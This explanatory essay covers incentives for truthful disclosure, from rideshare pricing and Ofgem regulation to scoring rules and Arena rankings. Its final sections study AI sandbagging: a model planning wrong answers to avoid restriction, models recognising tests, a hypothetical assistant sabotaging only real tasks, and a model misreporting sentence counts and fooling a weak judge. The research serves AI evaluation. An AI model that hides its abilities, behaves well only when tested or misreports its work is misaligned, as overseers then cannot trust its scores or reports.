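Wang and colleagues tried the theory on realistic data, using a public dataset of Uber and Lyft prices in Boston collected over one week in late November 2018. They imagined a rival company that wants to lure drivers away from Lyft and knows nothing about the rides. A driver's cost of switching is the price Lyft offers, since the rival has to beat it. They asked whether the driver would gain by telling the rival that it can base its prices on distance.

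The driver would gain from revealing distance, which has a correlation of 0.36 with Lyft's price. That is enough to change the rival's offers but leaves most of the variation in price hidden. The driver would do even better with some simple labels that show only whether a ride is longer than a certain distance. As the theorems suggest, the driver should conceal a label that separates out the shortest rides and reveal one that separates out the longest. For some cut-offs in between, garbling the label is best.

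In a second scenario, Uber already has a basic pricing model and offers a bonus on top of it to attract Lyft's drivers. Here a driver gains by revealing Lyft's surge multiplier, the factor by which Lyft raises prices when demand is high.

This is a calculation of what drivers would gain, and nobody observed drivers revealing or concealing anything. The dataset's prices only approximate what drivers earn. Wang and colleagues also chose the rival's value for a ride, setting it at one and a half times the highest cost so that the rival wouldn't offer everyone the same extreme price. Real companies know that distance matters, so in the analysis it stands in for some metric they have missed. Wang and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration, and suggest that an organisation acting for drivers could use the same method to decide what to tell a platform.

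### What if the agent can lie or wait?

The model assumes that the agent can't lie about a metric after revealing it. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that platforms and regulators can often collect the data themselves or compel agents to report it. But English ambulance trusts altered the response times they reported, even though the government knew exactly what it had asked them to record.

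The evaluator can tolerate some lying. In the example with a threshold of 0.7, suppose it keeps paying 0.70 for easy tasks and 1 for hard ones, and the agent reports some easy tasks as hard. The evaluator is still better off than before it learned of the metric, as long as the agent misreports no more than about 70% of the easy tasks. But an agent who could lie freely would misreport all of them, and the evaluator's gain would fall to 0.50. An evaluator who expected this would ignore the labels and return to a single price of 0.75.

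The agent might also change the metric's value without lying about it. In the model, X is a fixed fact about the task, but once distance affects pay, drivers have a reason to take longer routes. A metric that an agent reveals in good faith can therefore become as easy to game as any other.

The agent also has to decide whether to reveal the metric before it sees the metric's value. Without this assumption, concealment is harder to sustain. For example, the agent does best to conceal the metric that shows whether the cost exceeds 0.2. But an agent that already knows its next task will cost 0.5 could get 0.85 for it instead of 0.75 by revealing the metric now. It would gain 0.10 on this task and lose an average of 0.05 on each later one, so concealment is better for it only if it expects to do more than two further tasks. A driver who is about to quit therefore has good reason to reveal the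 metric, and so does one who thinks another driver will reveal it anyway.

*From Design to Disclosure* gives a more general reason why the timing of an agent's decision about what to disclose may matter less than it seems. It shows that, in a broad class of disclosure games, any payoffs an agent could achieve by committing to a disclosure policy before learning its type can also arise, at least approximately, if it decides afterward. But the evaluator in these games knows what the agent might disclose, so the result doesn't cover a metric the evaluator has never thought of.

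A further assumption is that the agent knows which metrics matter. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) compares an algorithm that uses the same long list of characteristics for everyone with a human evaluator who considers fewer but lets people explain their circumstances. For example, a patient who feels dizzy could tell a doctor that she has been fasting, but an algorithm with no input for fasting would not receive that information.

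If people have no idea which of their unusual characteristics matter, the expected benefit of supplying even the most favourable ones shrinks towards zero as the number of characteristics grows. Someone who wants an accurate evaluation should then prefer the algorithm to the human. Under some mild conditions, 14 characteristics are enough for this result if the algorithm sees 90% of them and the human sees 10%. The result can fail if only a few characteristics matter, or if people already know what some of theirs predict. Drivers probably know that distance and surge pricing affect what they earn. The developer of a new AI model may be much less sure which measurements would reveal its risks.

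### What AI developers report about themselves

AI developers usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, describing how they tested each new model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 of these reports and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report on each subject, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one.

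Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because a release report scores zero on every subject it leaves out, while an outside study is usually included because it evaluated one of the subjects. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

Changes over time are better evidence that developers chose to stay silent. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental costs, and the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Reporting on bias also declined overall, but rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data. With so few models per quarter, a single developer's habits can move the average a lot.

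Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said they downplayed bias in the current political climate, which fits the idea that silence is safest when the audience's preferences are uncertain. A developer in the study said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

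If unravelling worked, readers would treat a missing energy figure as a sign of high energy use, and all but the worst developers would publish theirs. Readers must know that such figures are possible, because developers used to publish them. They may be too trusting, as many of the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were, or they may not care enough about energy use for silence to hurt the developer. Doubt about the evidence may also contribute, since one interviewee said some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes the environmental impact hard to work out. For privacy and labour conditions, Reuel and colleagues think the lack of reliable methods explains much of the silence.

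Only 8% of the release reports covered the conditions of data workers and moderators, and outsiders did little to fill the gap because they depend on developers for the facts. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing and similarly found that the cards largely neglected six of them, mostly social or related to labour. Disclosure varied more between model families than within them, which suggests that it depends heavily on the developer's general practice.

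These studies test how developers treat topics that outsiders already know to ask about, so they can't show how often developers know of an important metric that nobody else has considered, which is the case Wang and colleagues model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers would find it harder to report selectively if their model cards had to agree with their licences and usage policies. That would expose contradictions, but a developer that writes all three documents can leave the same thing out of each. The paper's other suggestion, independent audits, therefore looks stronger.

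*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, comes closer to the problem Dye identified. It asks developers whether they evaluated earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic constraints kept any evaluations unpublished. It also suggests cryptographic commitments, which let a developer keep a document private now and prove later that it existed on a certain date. If developers answer honestly, readers can tell whether a developer withheld a missing result or never ran the test. If a metric isn't on the template, the evaluator still has to hope that the developer gains by mentioning it, or offer to pay for the information.

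## Can an evaluator pay for truthful reports?

An evaluator that pays for information has to make a true report earn more than a convenient one. This is easiest when later events show whether the report was right, and it gets harder the less the evaluator can check.

### Letting the agent choose its target

Soviet planners gave each factory a production target and a bonus for meeting it, so managers had good reason to understate what their factories could make. The planners could have dropped targets and paid a fixed rate per unit, but they needed to know in advance how much each factory would produce, because other factories relied on its goods. Under a reform that began in 1971, a manager could earn a bigger bonus by choosing a higher target. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out when a manager earns the most under this scheme by reporting honestly.

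Suppose a plant earns 0.4 for each unit of the target it chooses. It gets another 0.2 for each unit it makes above the target and loses 0.6 for each unit it falls short. A plant that can make 100 units would earn:

| Target the plant chooses | Bonus for the target | Adjustment for actual output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | +4 | 36 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 | 48 | −12 | 36 |

A unit is worth 0.4 if the manager has promised it but only 0.2 if he hasn't, so he loses by hiding capacity. He also loses by exaggerating, because each unit he promises and can't deliver earns 0.4 and costs 0.6. Honesty is best for him whenever the rate for extra units is lower than the rate for promised units and the rate for missing units is higher. The Soviet rules set the rate for extra units at least 30% below the rate for promised units, and the rate for missing units at least 30% above it.

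A manager who isn't sure how much his plant can make will choose a target that he has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of meeting, where α is the rate for extra units, β for promised units and γ for missing ones. In the example that chance is 50%, so the target is the manager's median estimate. If the planners raised the penalty for missing units from 0.6 to 1, he would choose a target he had a 75% chance of meeting. Weitzman suggests a high penalty for basic materials, since a shortfall there can hold up many other factories. A manager who dislikes risk will choose a lower target than the formula implies.

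The scheme stops working if planners use this year's report to set next year's terms, which is the ratchet effect that Nove's wise director feared. In the full version, the planners first propose a target with a basic bonus attached, and the 0.4 applies to the difference between that target and the one the manager chooses. Suppose they take this year's chosen target as next year's proposal and leave the basic bonus unchanged. A manager who reports 80 and produces 100 then loses 4 this year but gains 8 next year, because the planners' proposal is 20 units lower.

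The planners could look at actual output instead of the report, but then the manager would have reason to produce less. If he promises and produces only 80, he loses 8 this year and gains 8 next year, with less work for his plant this year.

Weitzman thought the reform made this problem much less acute, because planners were supposed to fix the terms for five years at a time, but he left it out of his model. Snowberger's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977) began to analyse it over two periods. Grigoriadis attributes the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet effect, though only in lecture notes. Other explanations are possible. Weitzman mentions reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the scheme, and he found no sign that planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

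### Ofgem's scheme for electricity networks

Weitzman suggested using the same kind of scheme for government contracts when the contractor can predict costs better than the government can. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, had a similar problem with the companies that run local electricity networks. Every few years it sets how much they may recover from customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it has an incentive to make its costs look high.

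From 2004, Ofgem used an "information quality incentive" to discourage inflated forecasts. The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling by the Competition and Markets Authority on an appeal against Ofgem, explains how the scheme worked in the price control that began in 2015. Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient spending, and the comparison had three effects:

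- The allowance was a weighted average, with 75% of the weight on Ofgem's estimate and 25% on the company's forecast.
- A company with a lower forecast kept a larger share of any saving (and bore a larger share of any overspend). The share ranged from 45% to 65%.
- A company with a lower forecast also received a larger upfront reward, while one with a high forecast paid a penalty.

The table shows the results for a company that expects to spend exactly what Ofgem considers efficient. All figures are percentages of that amount, and the gains are rounded.

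| Company's forecast | Gain before upfront payment | Upfront reward or penalty | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

Without the upfront payment, the company would do best to forecast the highest costs it could get away with. The payment makes an honest forecast its best choice, even when its costs are higher. A company that expects to spend 115 will lose money whatever it forecasts, but it loses least by forecasting 115.

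The ten companies whose plans went through this process belonged to five groups. Their forecasts were between 3.8% and 13.4% above Ofgem's estimates. All five groups would lose money under the scheme if they spent what they had forecast, from £9.5 million for Electricity North West to £345 million for UK Power Networks. If they spent only what Ofgem thought efficient, each would gain between £30 million and £75 million.

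The companies' high forecasts may have been honest, since Ofgem's estimates could have been too low. But Ofgem (2018) found that over successive price controls the companies had systematically forecast more than they went on to spend, even though accurate forecasts would have earned them more. Nearly all the companies wanted to keep the scheme, and said Ofgem had ignored particular reasons why costs had turned out lower than expected.

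The payments are part of the explanation. The loss from a wrong forecast grows roughly with the square of the error, so moderate exaggeration costs little. UK Power Networks forecast spending 13.4% more than Ofgem thought efficient. If it had privately expected to spend only Ofgem's figure, that forecast would have cost it about half a percent of its spending, or roughly £30 million over eight years.

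The payoff table also treats Ofgem's estimate as fixed, but Ofgem based that estimate partly on the companies' submissions. It compared their costs and started from the level that the most efficient quarter of companies achieved. On the table's scale, a company would gain about 0.3% of spending if Ofgem's estimate rose by half a percent, more than it would lose by forecasting 10% too much. A single company might not raise the estimate that much, but several exaggerating at once could.

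Ofgem also changed the scheme after the companies had submitted their plans. It had said that a company would break even if it forecast Ofgem's own figure and spent that amount. It later cut its estimates because it thought the companies had asked for too much to cover rising input prices and promised too few savings from smart grids. No company then qualified for an upfront reward, so Ofgem moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9. This cost customers about £290 million. The supplier British Gas appealed, arguing that a change made after the forecasts were submitted could not have improved them.

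Both sides accepted that last point but disagreed about how companies would behave in the next round. British Gas thought they would now expect Ofgem to protect them from the consequences of bad forecasts, while Ofgem thought they would stop trusting its promises if it didn't reward good ones. Moving the break-even point gives every company the same extra amount, so it doesn't change which forecast is best for a company to submit. But the CMA accepted that unexpected changes of this kind can damage the regulator's credibility, and that Ofgem had grounds for some adjustment. It upheld the complaint only in part. According to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*, the CMA's decision reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4%.

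The trade magazine Utility Week then reported that Ofgem planned to drop the scheme from the next round of price controls. Oxera (2020) describes two proposed replacements for electricity distribution, and Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Decision* (2020) has a chapter on them. One bases the share of savings a company keeps on Ofgem's confidence in the cost estimates. The other, the Business Plan Incentive, rewards ambitious, high-quality plans. Oxera reports that six of eight companies received a reward under this incentive in the latest decisions for transmission and gas networks, worth at most 0.118 percentage points of return on equity. These replacements rely more on the regulator's judgment and less on a formula that makes honesty the best choice.

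### Forecasts of events

An evaluator may want to know how likely an event is, such as a flood or a patient's death. A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the probability she states and what then happens, so that she expects the highest payment when she states the probability she believes. One such rule subtracts from her payment the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

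Suppose she thinks the chance of a flood is 70%. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% or 50%, it rises to 0.25. In general, if she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so she does best when p equals q.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the evaluator paid the forecaster the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for an honest 70% forecast of a flood, but 0.70 for claiming that a flood was certain. The Soviet bonus, by contrast, is close to a proper scoring rule, except that it elicits a point in the range of possible outputs, such as the median, rather than a probability.

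These rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. With the squared penalty, the forecaster's choices look like this:

| Forecast | Extra care | True risk of death | Expected penalty |
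|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 70% | no | 90% | 0.13 |
| 20% | no | 90% | 0.58 |

Every forecast here leads the hospital to act in a way that makes the forecast wrong. The forecaster gets the smallest penalty by saying exactly 70%, but the hospital then withholds care that would save most of the patients.

If the hospital instead asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the better option, the forecaster still has a reason to lie, because her expected penalty is lower when the outcome is easier to predict. If she is honest, the hospital gives extra care and her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she claims that patients have a 95% chance of dying with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The hospital then checks only her forecast for patients without extra care, which is an accurate 90%, and her expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

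Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is general. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster honest if the evaluator always picks the option that looks best. The evaluator could sometimes pick options at random, so that any forecast might be checked, but a hospital can't withhold care for that purpose. The evaluator could also pay the forecaster according to how well the patient does, but it would have to put a value on every possible outcome.

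Hudson proposes hiring two or more forecasters and scoring each against the others. A forecaster who steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome then gains nothing, because her rival's forecasts become easier too. For each option, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster says 95% of patients will die with extra care and the other honestly says 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the liar's expected penalty is 0.56 higher than her rival's. If both lie, either one can outscore the other by telling the truth.

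The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters may share a mistake, particularly if they are copies of one AI model, and competition between them would not expose it. In Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated environment, training forecasters to compete in this way made them more accurate, led to better decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

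### When nobody can check the answer

A platform that asks buyers whether a seller was helpful may never find out who was right. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed checking each person's report against someone else's, a method called peer prediction. The platform uses one buyer's report to forecast another's, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

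Suppose half of all sellers are good. Buyers have a good experience 80% of the time with a good seller and 20% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a good experience should think there is a 68% chance that the next buyer will have one too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After a bad experience, she should think the chance is 32%. The platform enters a forecast on her behalf of 68% if she reports a good experience and 32% if she reports a bad one.

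If the other buyer is honest, a truthful report has an expected penalty of 0.22 and a lie has one of 0.35, so a buyer does best by telling the truth. Paying buyers just for matching each other's reports would not always make honesty the best choice. If nearly all sellers were good, a buyer who had a bad experience would still expect the next buyer to report a good one, and would have to say "good" to match.

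But honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. If everyone else always says "good", a buyer who does the same gets a penalty of 0.10, and one who says "bad" gets 0.46, so nobody has a reason to start telling the truth. All the buyers also do better than they would if everyone were honest. They can also settle on saying the opposite of what they think, which leaves them as well off as under honesty.

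Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed one fix in 2013 for cases where people report on many items. Their method rewards people for agreeing on the same item and subtracts the rate at which they agree on different items. Buyers who always say "good" earn nothing, because they agree just as often about different sellers. Honest buyers in the example agree 68% of the time about the same seller and 50% about different ones, so they earn a positive reward on average.

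Even this can't show whether buyers agree because the seller was helpful or because they all based their reports on something easier to see, such as the price. The original method also requires the platform to know how reports should be related, and an evaluator facing an unknown unknown doesn't know that. If the evaluator can check even a few answers directly, it gains evidence that the reporters can't control by agreeing with each other.

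### Lower penalties for owning up

An inspector who catches only some violations can get violators to report truthfully by reducing the penalty for confessing. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose an inspector audits one factory in ten at random and fines violators £100,000. A factory that hides a violation expects to pay £10,000, so it does better to confess if the fine for confessing is £9,900.

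Factories are deterred almost as much as before, since breaking the rules costs £9,900 instead of an expected £10,000. But the inspector finds many more violations. If 200 of 1,000 factories have broken the rules, 100 random audits would catch about 20 of them. With the lower fine for confessing, all 200 come forward, and the inspector needs only 80 audits to keep checking a tenth of the rest. The inspector can also make sure that the factories that confessed repair the damage.

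A larger discount would bring in the same 200 confessions but weaken the deterrent. If the fine for confessing were £2,000, a factory would pay only that for a violation. The inspector also has to estimate the chance of detection correctly, and this can vary between factories. A factory that thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught expects to pay £5,000 and won't confess for £9,900. One with a 20% chance will confess and pay less than half the £20,000 it would otherwise expect to pay.

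If the inspector audits factories more often after they confess, they will consider the extra audits as well as the fine when deciding whether to confess, much as the Soviet manager considered next year's target. A discount on the fine also won't help with violations that the factory doesn't know about or that no audit could find. Some AI developers have tried a related idea, training models to admit misbehaviour without penalising them for the admission.

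### Paying someone else to check

The evaluator can also use a third party, but the third party's honesty depends on who hires and pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for some factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which they assigned at random to a new system. Under that system:

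- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

Among factories that still hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, like the ambulance response times in England that fell just under eight minutes.

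Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with other factories, and the worst polluters cut the most. This second result matters more, because honest reports do little for the public if nobody acts on them.

The factories received all the changes together, so the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects. It also relied on engineers with no stake in the results and on a regulator willing to punish serious violations. If auditors know no more than the evaluator about what to measure, they would report honestly but measure the wrong things.

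### Asking AI developers to rank their own models

Arena, the public ranking of AI models, can check developers' reports about their models only against noisy votes. Because the votes are noisy, a developer who submits near-copies of a model gets extra chances to come first by luck. If 20 developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/24, or about 21%.

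Hays and colleagues estimated how much copies could help in practice by simulating votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 2026 as the models' true quality. In categories such as coding, where pairs of models averaged fewer than 30 votes, one extra copy gained some models about eight places. Models at the very top or bottom gained little, because fewer others had similar scores.

Their remedy, "You-Rank-We-Rank", requires each developer to rank its own models. Arena calculates scores from the votes as usual, then lowers each model's score, if necessary, to the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

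Singh and colleagues, for example, submitted two identical models to Arena, and they scored 1052 and 1069. Under the ordinary rules, the developer's best score is 1069. With You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer has to rank the copies before seeing the votes. If it ranks the copy that gets 1069 first, it keeps that score. If it ranks the other first, both copies end up with 1052. Each outcome is equally likely, so its best score averages 1060.5, the same as for a single entry. With any number of copies, the developer's best score is that of the model it ranked first.

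The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a similar method for papers, asking authors to rank their own submissions. When reviewers' scores contradict an author's ranking, the method in effect averages those scores. Averaging would not remove the advantage a developer gets from entering copies on Arena. The developer would get 1069 if it picked the luckier copy and 1060.5 if it didn't, or about 1065 on average.

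Under You-Rank-We-Rank, a developer may still gain slightly by submitting copies, because a copy slightly changes the competition for other models. Arena doesn't need to know which models are copies, and the protection holds whatever ranking the developer submits. If the ranking is correct, the method also can't increase the largest error in any model's score.

Developers don't always have a reason to submit a correct ranking. Suppose a developer has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, and its only realistic hope is to come first among open-weight models. If it truthfully ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model could also lower the open one's score, so it is safer to rank the open model first.

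With enough votes, bad luck of this kind becomes rare and honesty is approximately the best policy, but by then copies bring little advantage. One of two variants that Hays and colleagues propose for smaller numbers of votes applies the correction separately within each category, such as open-weight models. A developer that enters each model only once then has no reason to misrank, however few votes there are. But two models may appear in one order on the open-weight list and the opposite order on the main list, which could confuse users.

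The other variant uses the developer's ranking only where the votes can't clearly separate two models. With enough votes, it produces the right order even if developers lie or don't know which of their models is better. Private testing could help developers find out, as long as Arena collects new votes after release.

In the simulations, adding a copy of a model raised its rank by almost nothing on average under the basic version of You-Rank-We-Rank, though a few models still rose by up to about two places. The resulting order was closer to the true one in all six categories tested. It usually remained closer when developers made mistakes ranking their own models, unless the mistakes were very large.

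These tests assume that voters follow Arena's statistical model exactly and that developers submit all their models at once. On a live ranking, a developer could enter one copy, wait for its score, then add another and rank it above the first. It could repeat this until a copy scored well by chance, recovering the advantage the method is meant to remove. To prevent this, Arena would have to limit how developers can add to their rankings after seeing the votes.

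## What can be learned from an AI model that may hide its abilities?

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that an AI model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and didn't use it. Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, makes these two cases look the same. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It worked out the right answers, then planned to get enough wrong to stay under a 50% threshold. Before submitting, it reasoned that this might really be a test of its ethics, and gave the correct answers instead.

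The model's last step is an example of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test as a test. A model with this ability could hide its other abilities during testing, or behave well only while someone is checking. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar with ordinary software that detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A model can't solve a problem that is beyond it unless it cheats, so its score is a lower bound on its ability. That helps a customer who wants to know whether the model is useful, but a regulator who wants to know whether it is harmless needs an upper bound, which the score doesn't provide if the model may be sandbagging.

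### Evidence from tests and system cards

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) reviews recent evidence on both behaviours. In experiments from 2024, models underperformed after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions or "unlearning" (training that removes an ability). The experiments show that models can sandbag when they have a reason to, but not how often they would do so without researchers supplying one.

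Evaluation awareness is better documented. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use much better than chance. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that the model often reasoned explicitly about the purpose of an evaluation. According to Anthropic's 2026 reports, a version of a model related to Mythos 5 became more aware of its grader during training, and Claude Opus 5 can distinguish evaluations from real use when asked but rarely mentions that it thinks it is being tested in more realistic tests. It may not have recognised those tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Evaluators who count only spontaneous remarks may therefore underestimate awareness.

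Researchers have had limited success in bringing out hidden abilities. In the studies that Bergemann and colleagues cite, concealment tends to survive countermeasures, and models can resist even additional training designed to draw out an ability. Another approach is to add a small amount of noise to the model to try to disrupt the concealment more than the ability.

### Making tests look like real use

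Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model to study what an evaluator can learn from a strategic AI. In one example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and will release it to do 10,000 real tasks only if all the test code is secure. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would rather write code with security holes.

If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a random 1% of tasks, whether or not they were tests, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests. But if it can always recognise a test, it will write secure code in every test and sabotage the real tasks. The company then learns nothing about the assistant's intentions, however many tests it runs.

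Suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, so it has to sabotage both at the same rate, p. If it values only sabotage after release, its best choice is the p that maximises p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten of the 10,000 real tasks. Realistic tests would catch it most of the time and limit the damage when they didn't. This result depends heavily on what the assistant wants. If it valued a secure piece of code even 1/500 as much as a sabotaged one, it would never risk sabotage.

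A model might recognise some situations as tests or real use but not others. If real tasks sometimes contain clues that could never appear in a test, the model can write secure code until it sees such a clue, and sabotage the code only then. It will pass every test, and adding more tests won't help. If clues appear only in some of the tests and never in real tasks, the model may do best to sabotage whenever it sees no clue, and extra tests can still catch it. To judge whether more testing is worthwhile, an evaluator therefore has to study what real use looks like to the model, as well as how realistic the tests are.

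### Permissions that depend on demonstrated ability

An evaluator can also try to remove the reason for sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues study how a model's permissions should depend on its test results if the model can hide ability but can't fake it.

Suppose an AI model decides how much to spend on a task. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the model can see it. The evaluator's loss is the squared difference between the amount spent and θ. The model has a bias b, so it prefers to spend θ + b. Its ability, c, is the most it can spend. After testing the model, the evaluator sets a cap on spending. The model then spends θ + b, c or the cap, whichever is lowest.

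An evaluator who knew b and c would set the cap at 1 − b or c, whichever is lower. Raising a cap slightly helps when the right amount is above the cap, and hurts when the right amount is below it but the model would spend past the cap if allowed. The right amount can be above the cap by at most 1 minus the cap, and below a binding cap by at most b. The two effects balance when these distances are equal, which gives a cap of 1 − b.

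The evaluator doesn't know c, however, and the model can choose to score lower than it is able to. Bergemann and colleagues show that the model has no reason to do this as long as the cap never falls when demonstrated ability rises. If a score of 0.75 earned a looser cap than a score of 1, a model with an ability of 1 would aim for 0.75. Whether this constraint costs the evaluator anything depends on how bias changes with ability:

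| Bias | Ability | Bias at that ability | Best cap with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with ability (0.5 − 0.4c) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Falls with ability (0.5 − 0.4c) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rises with ability (0.4c − 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Rises with ability (0.4c − 0.1) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When more capable models are less biased, the evaluator should give the more capable model the looser cap, so that model gains nothing by scoring low. The weaker model can't pass the test required for a cap of 0.9. The evaluator can therefore do as well by testing as it could with full knowledge.

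For these two models, though, a single cap of 0.9 would work just as well, because the weaker one can't exceed 0.5 anyway. Testing helps more when a fairly able model is badly biased. If one kind of model had an ability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.5, and the other had an ability of 1 and no bias, the best caps would be 0.5 and 1, respectively. If the two kinds were equally common, the best single cap would be about 0.65, and testing would reduce the average loss by more than a fifth.

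When bias rises with ability, the more capable model should have a cap of 0.7 but can get 0.75 by posing as the weaker one. The evaluator can't stop this by making the test harder, because the model fails on purpose. The best available rule gives both models the same cap, about 0.745 if they are equally common. An evaluator with no test would choose the same cap, so the test doesn't help.

Bias could also be greatest at a middling level of ability. In another example, an evaluator who knew the model's ability would set the cap at 0.6 for an ability of 0.6, 0.52 for 0.75, and 0.92 for 1. An evaluator who doesn't know the ability has to put a range of middling models under one cap, but can still offer a looser cap to models that prove they are very able.

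Which pattern real AI models follow is an empirical question. In OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond their authorised target, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol often did and GPT-6 Astra never did, which fits a bias that falls as ability rises. But the two models probably also differ in their safety training. A model that can hide its abilities may also be able to hide its bias, so an evaluator can't simply test for both and plot one against the other. The theory also assumes the evaluator already knows the bias at each level of ability, but real models of equal ability may have very different aims.

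This matters because several AI developers' safety policies make a model's release depend on its test results. Anthropic's 2024 policy required stricter safeguards for models with more potential for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework said it would not release a model that reached a "High" level of capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. These rules are sensible if more capable models are more dangerous, but they also give a strategic model a reason to score low. A developer that can't rule out sandbagging would need evidence from outside the model's control, or would have to apply the stricter safeguards to models with low scores too.

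### Rewarding a model for owning up

An evaluator can ask a model what it did instead of inferring this from its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user and then receives a request for a "confession". In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

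During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the original answer. A model that gets a high reward by cheating can therefore keep that reward and earn another by admitting what it did. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "12" and "18" even though the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

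OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average across these tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved half the time, but 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. Only the first rate would be impressive, so the average alone is little help in judging how far to trust a clean report.

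A second experiment supports the idea more strongly. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, which got worse according to a stronger judge. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. The model could presumably have fooled the weak judge with false confessions too, but telling the truth was an easier way to earn the reward.

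A lie about sandbagging may be harder to catch than other lies a model tells about its work. A false claim to have written 12 words is easy to check, and a false account of complicated work has to fit the evidence. But a model that is sandbagging can say "I tried but couldn't solve it", which is short, plausible and hard to disprove. OpenAI mentions sandbagging as something a model could admit, but good results in getting models to admit they broke instructions don't show that a model would reveal an ability it had successfully hidden.

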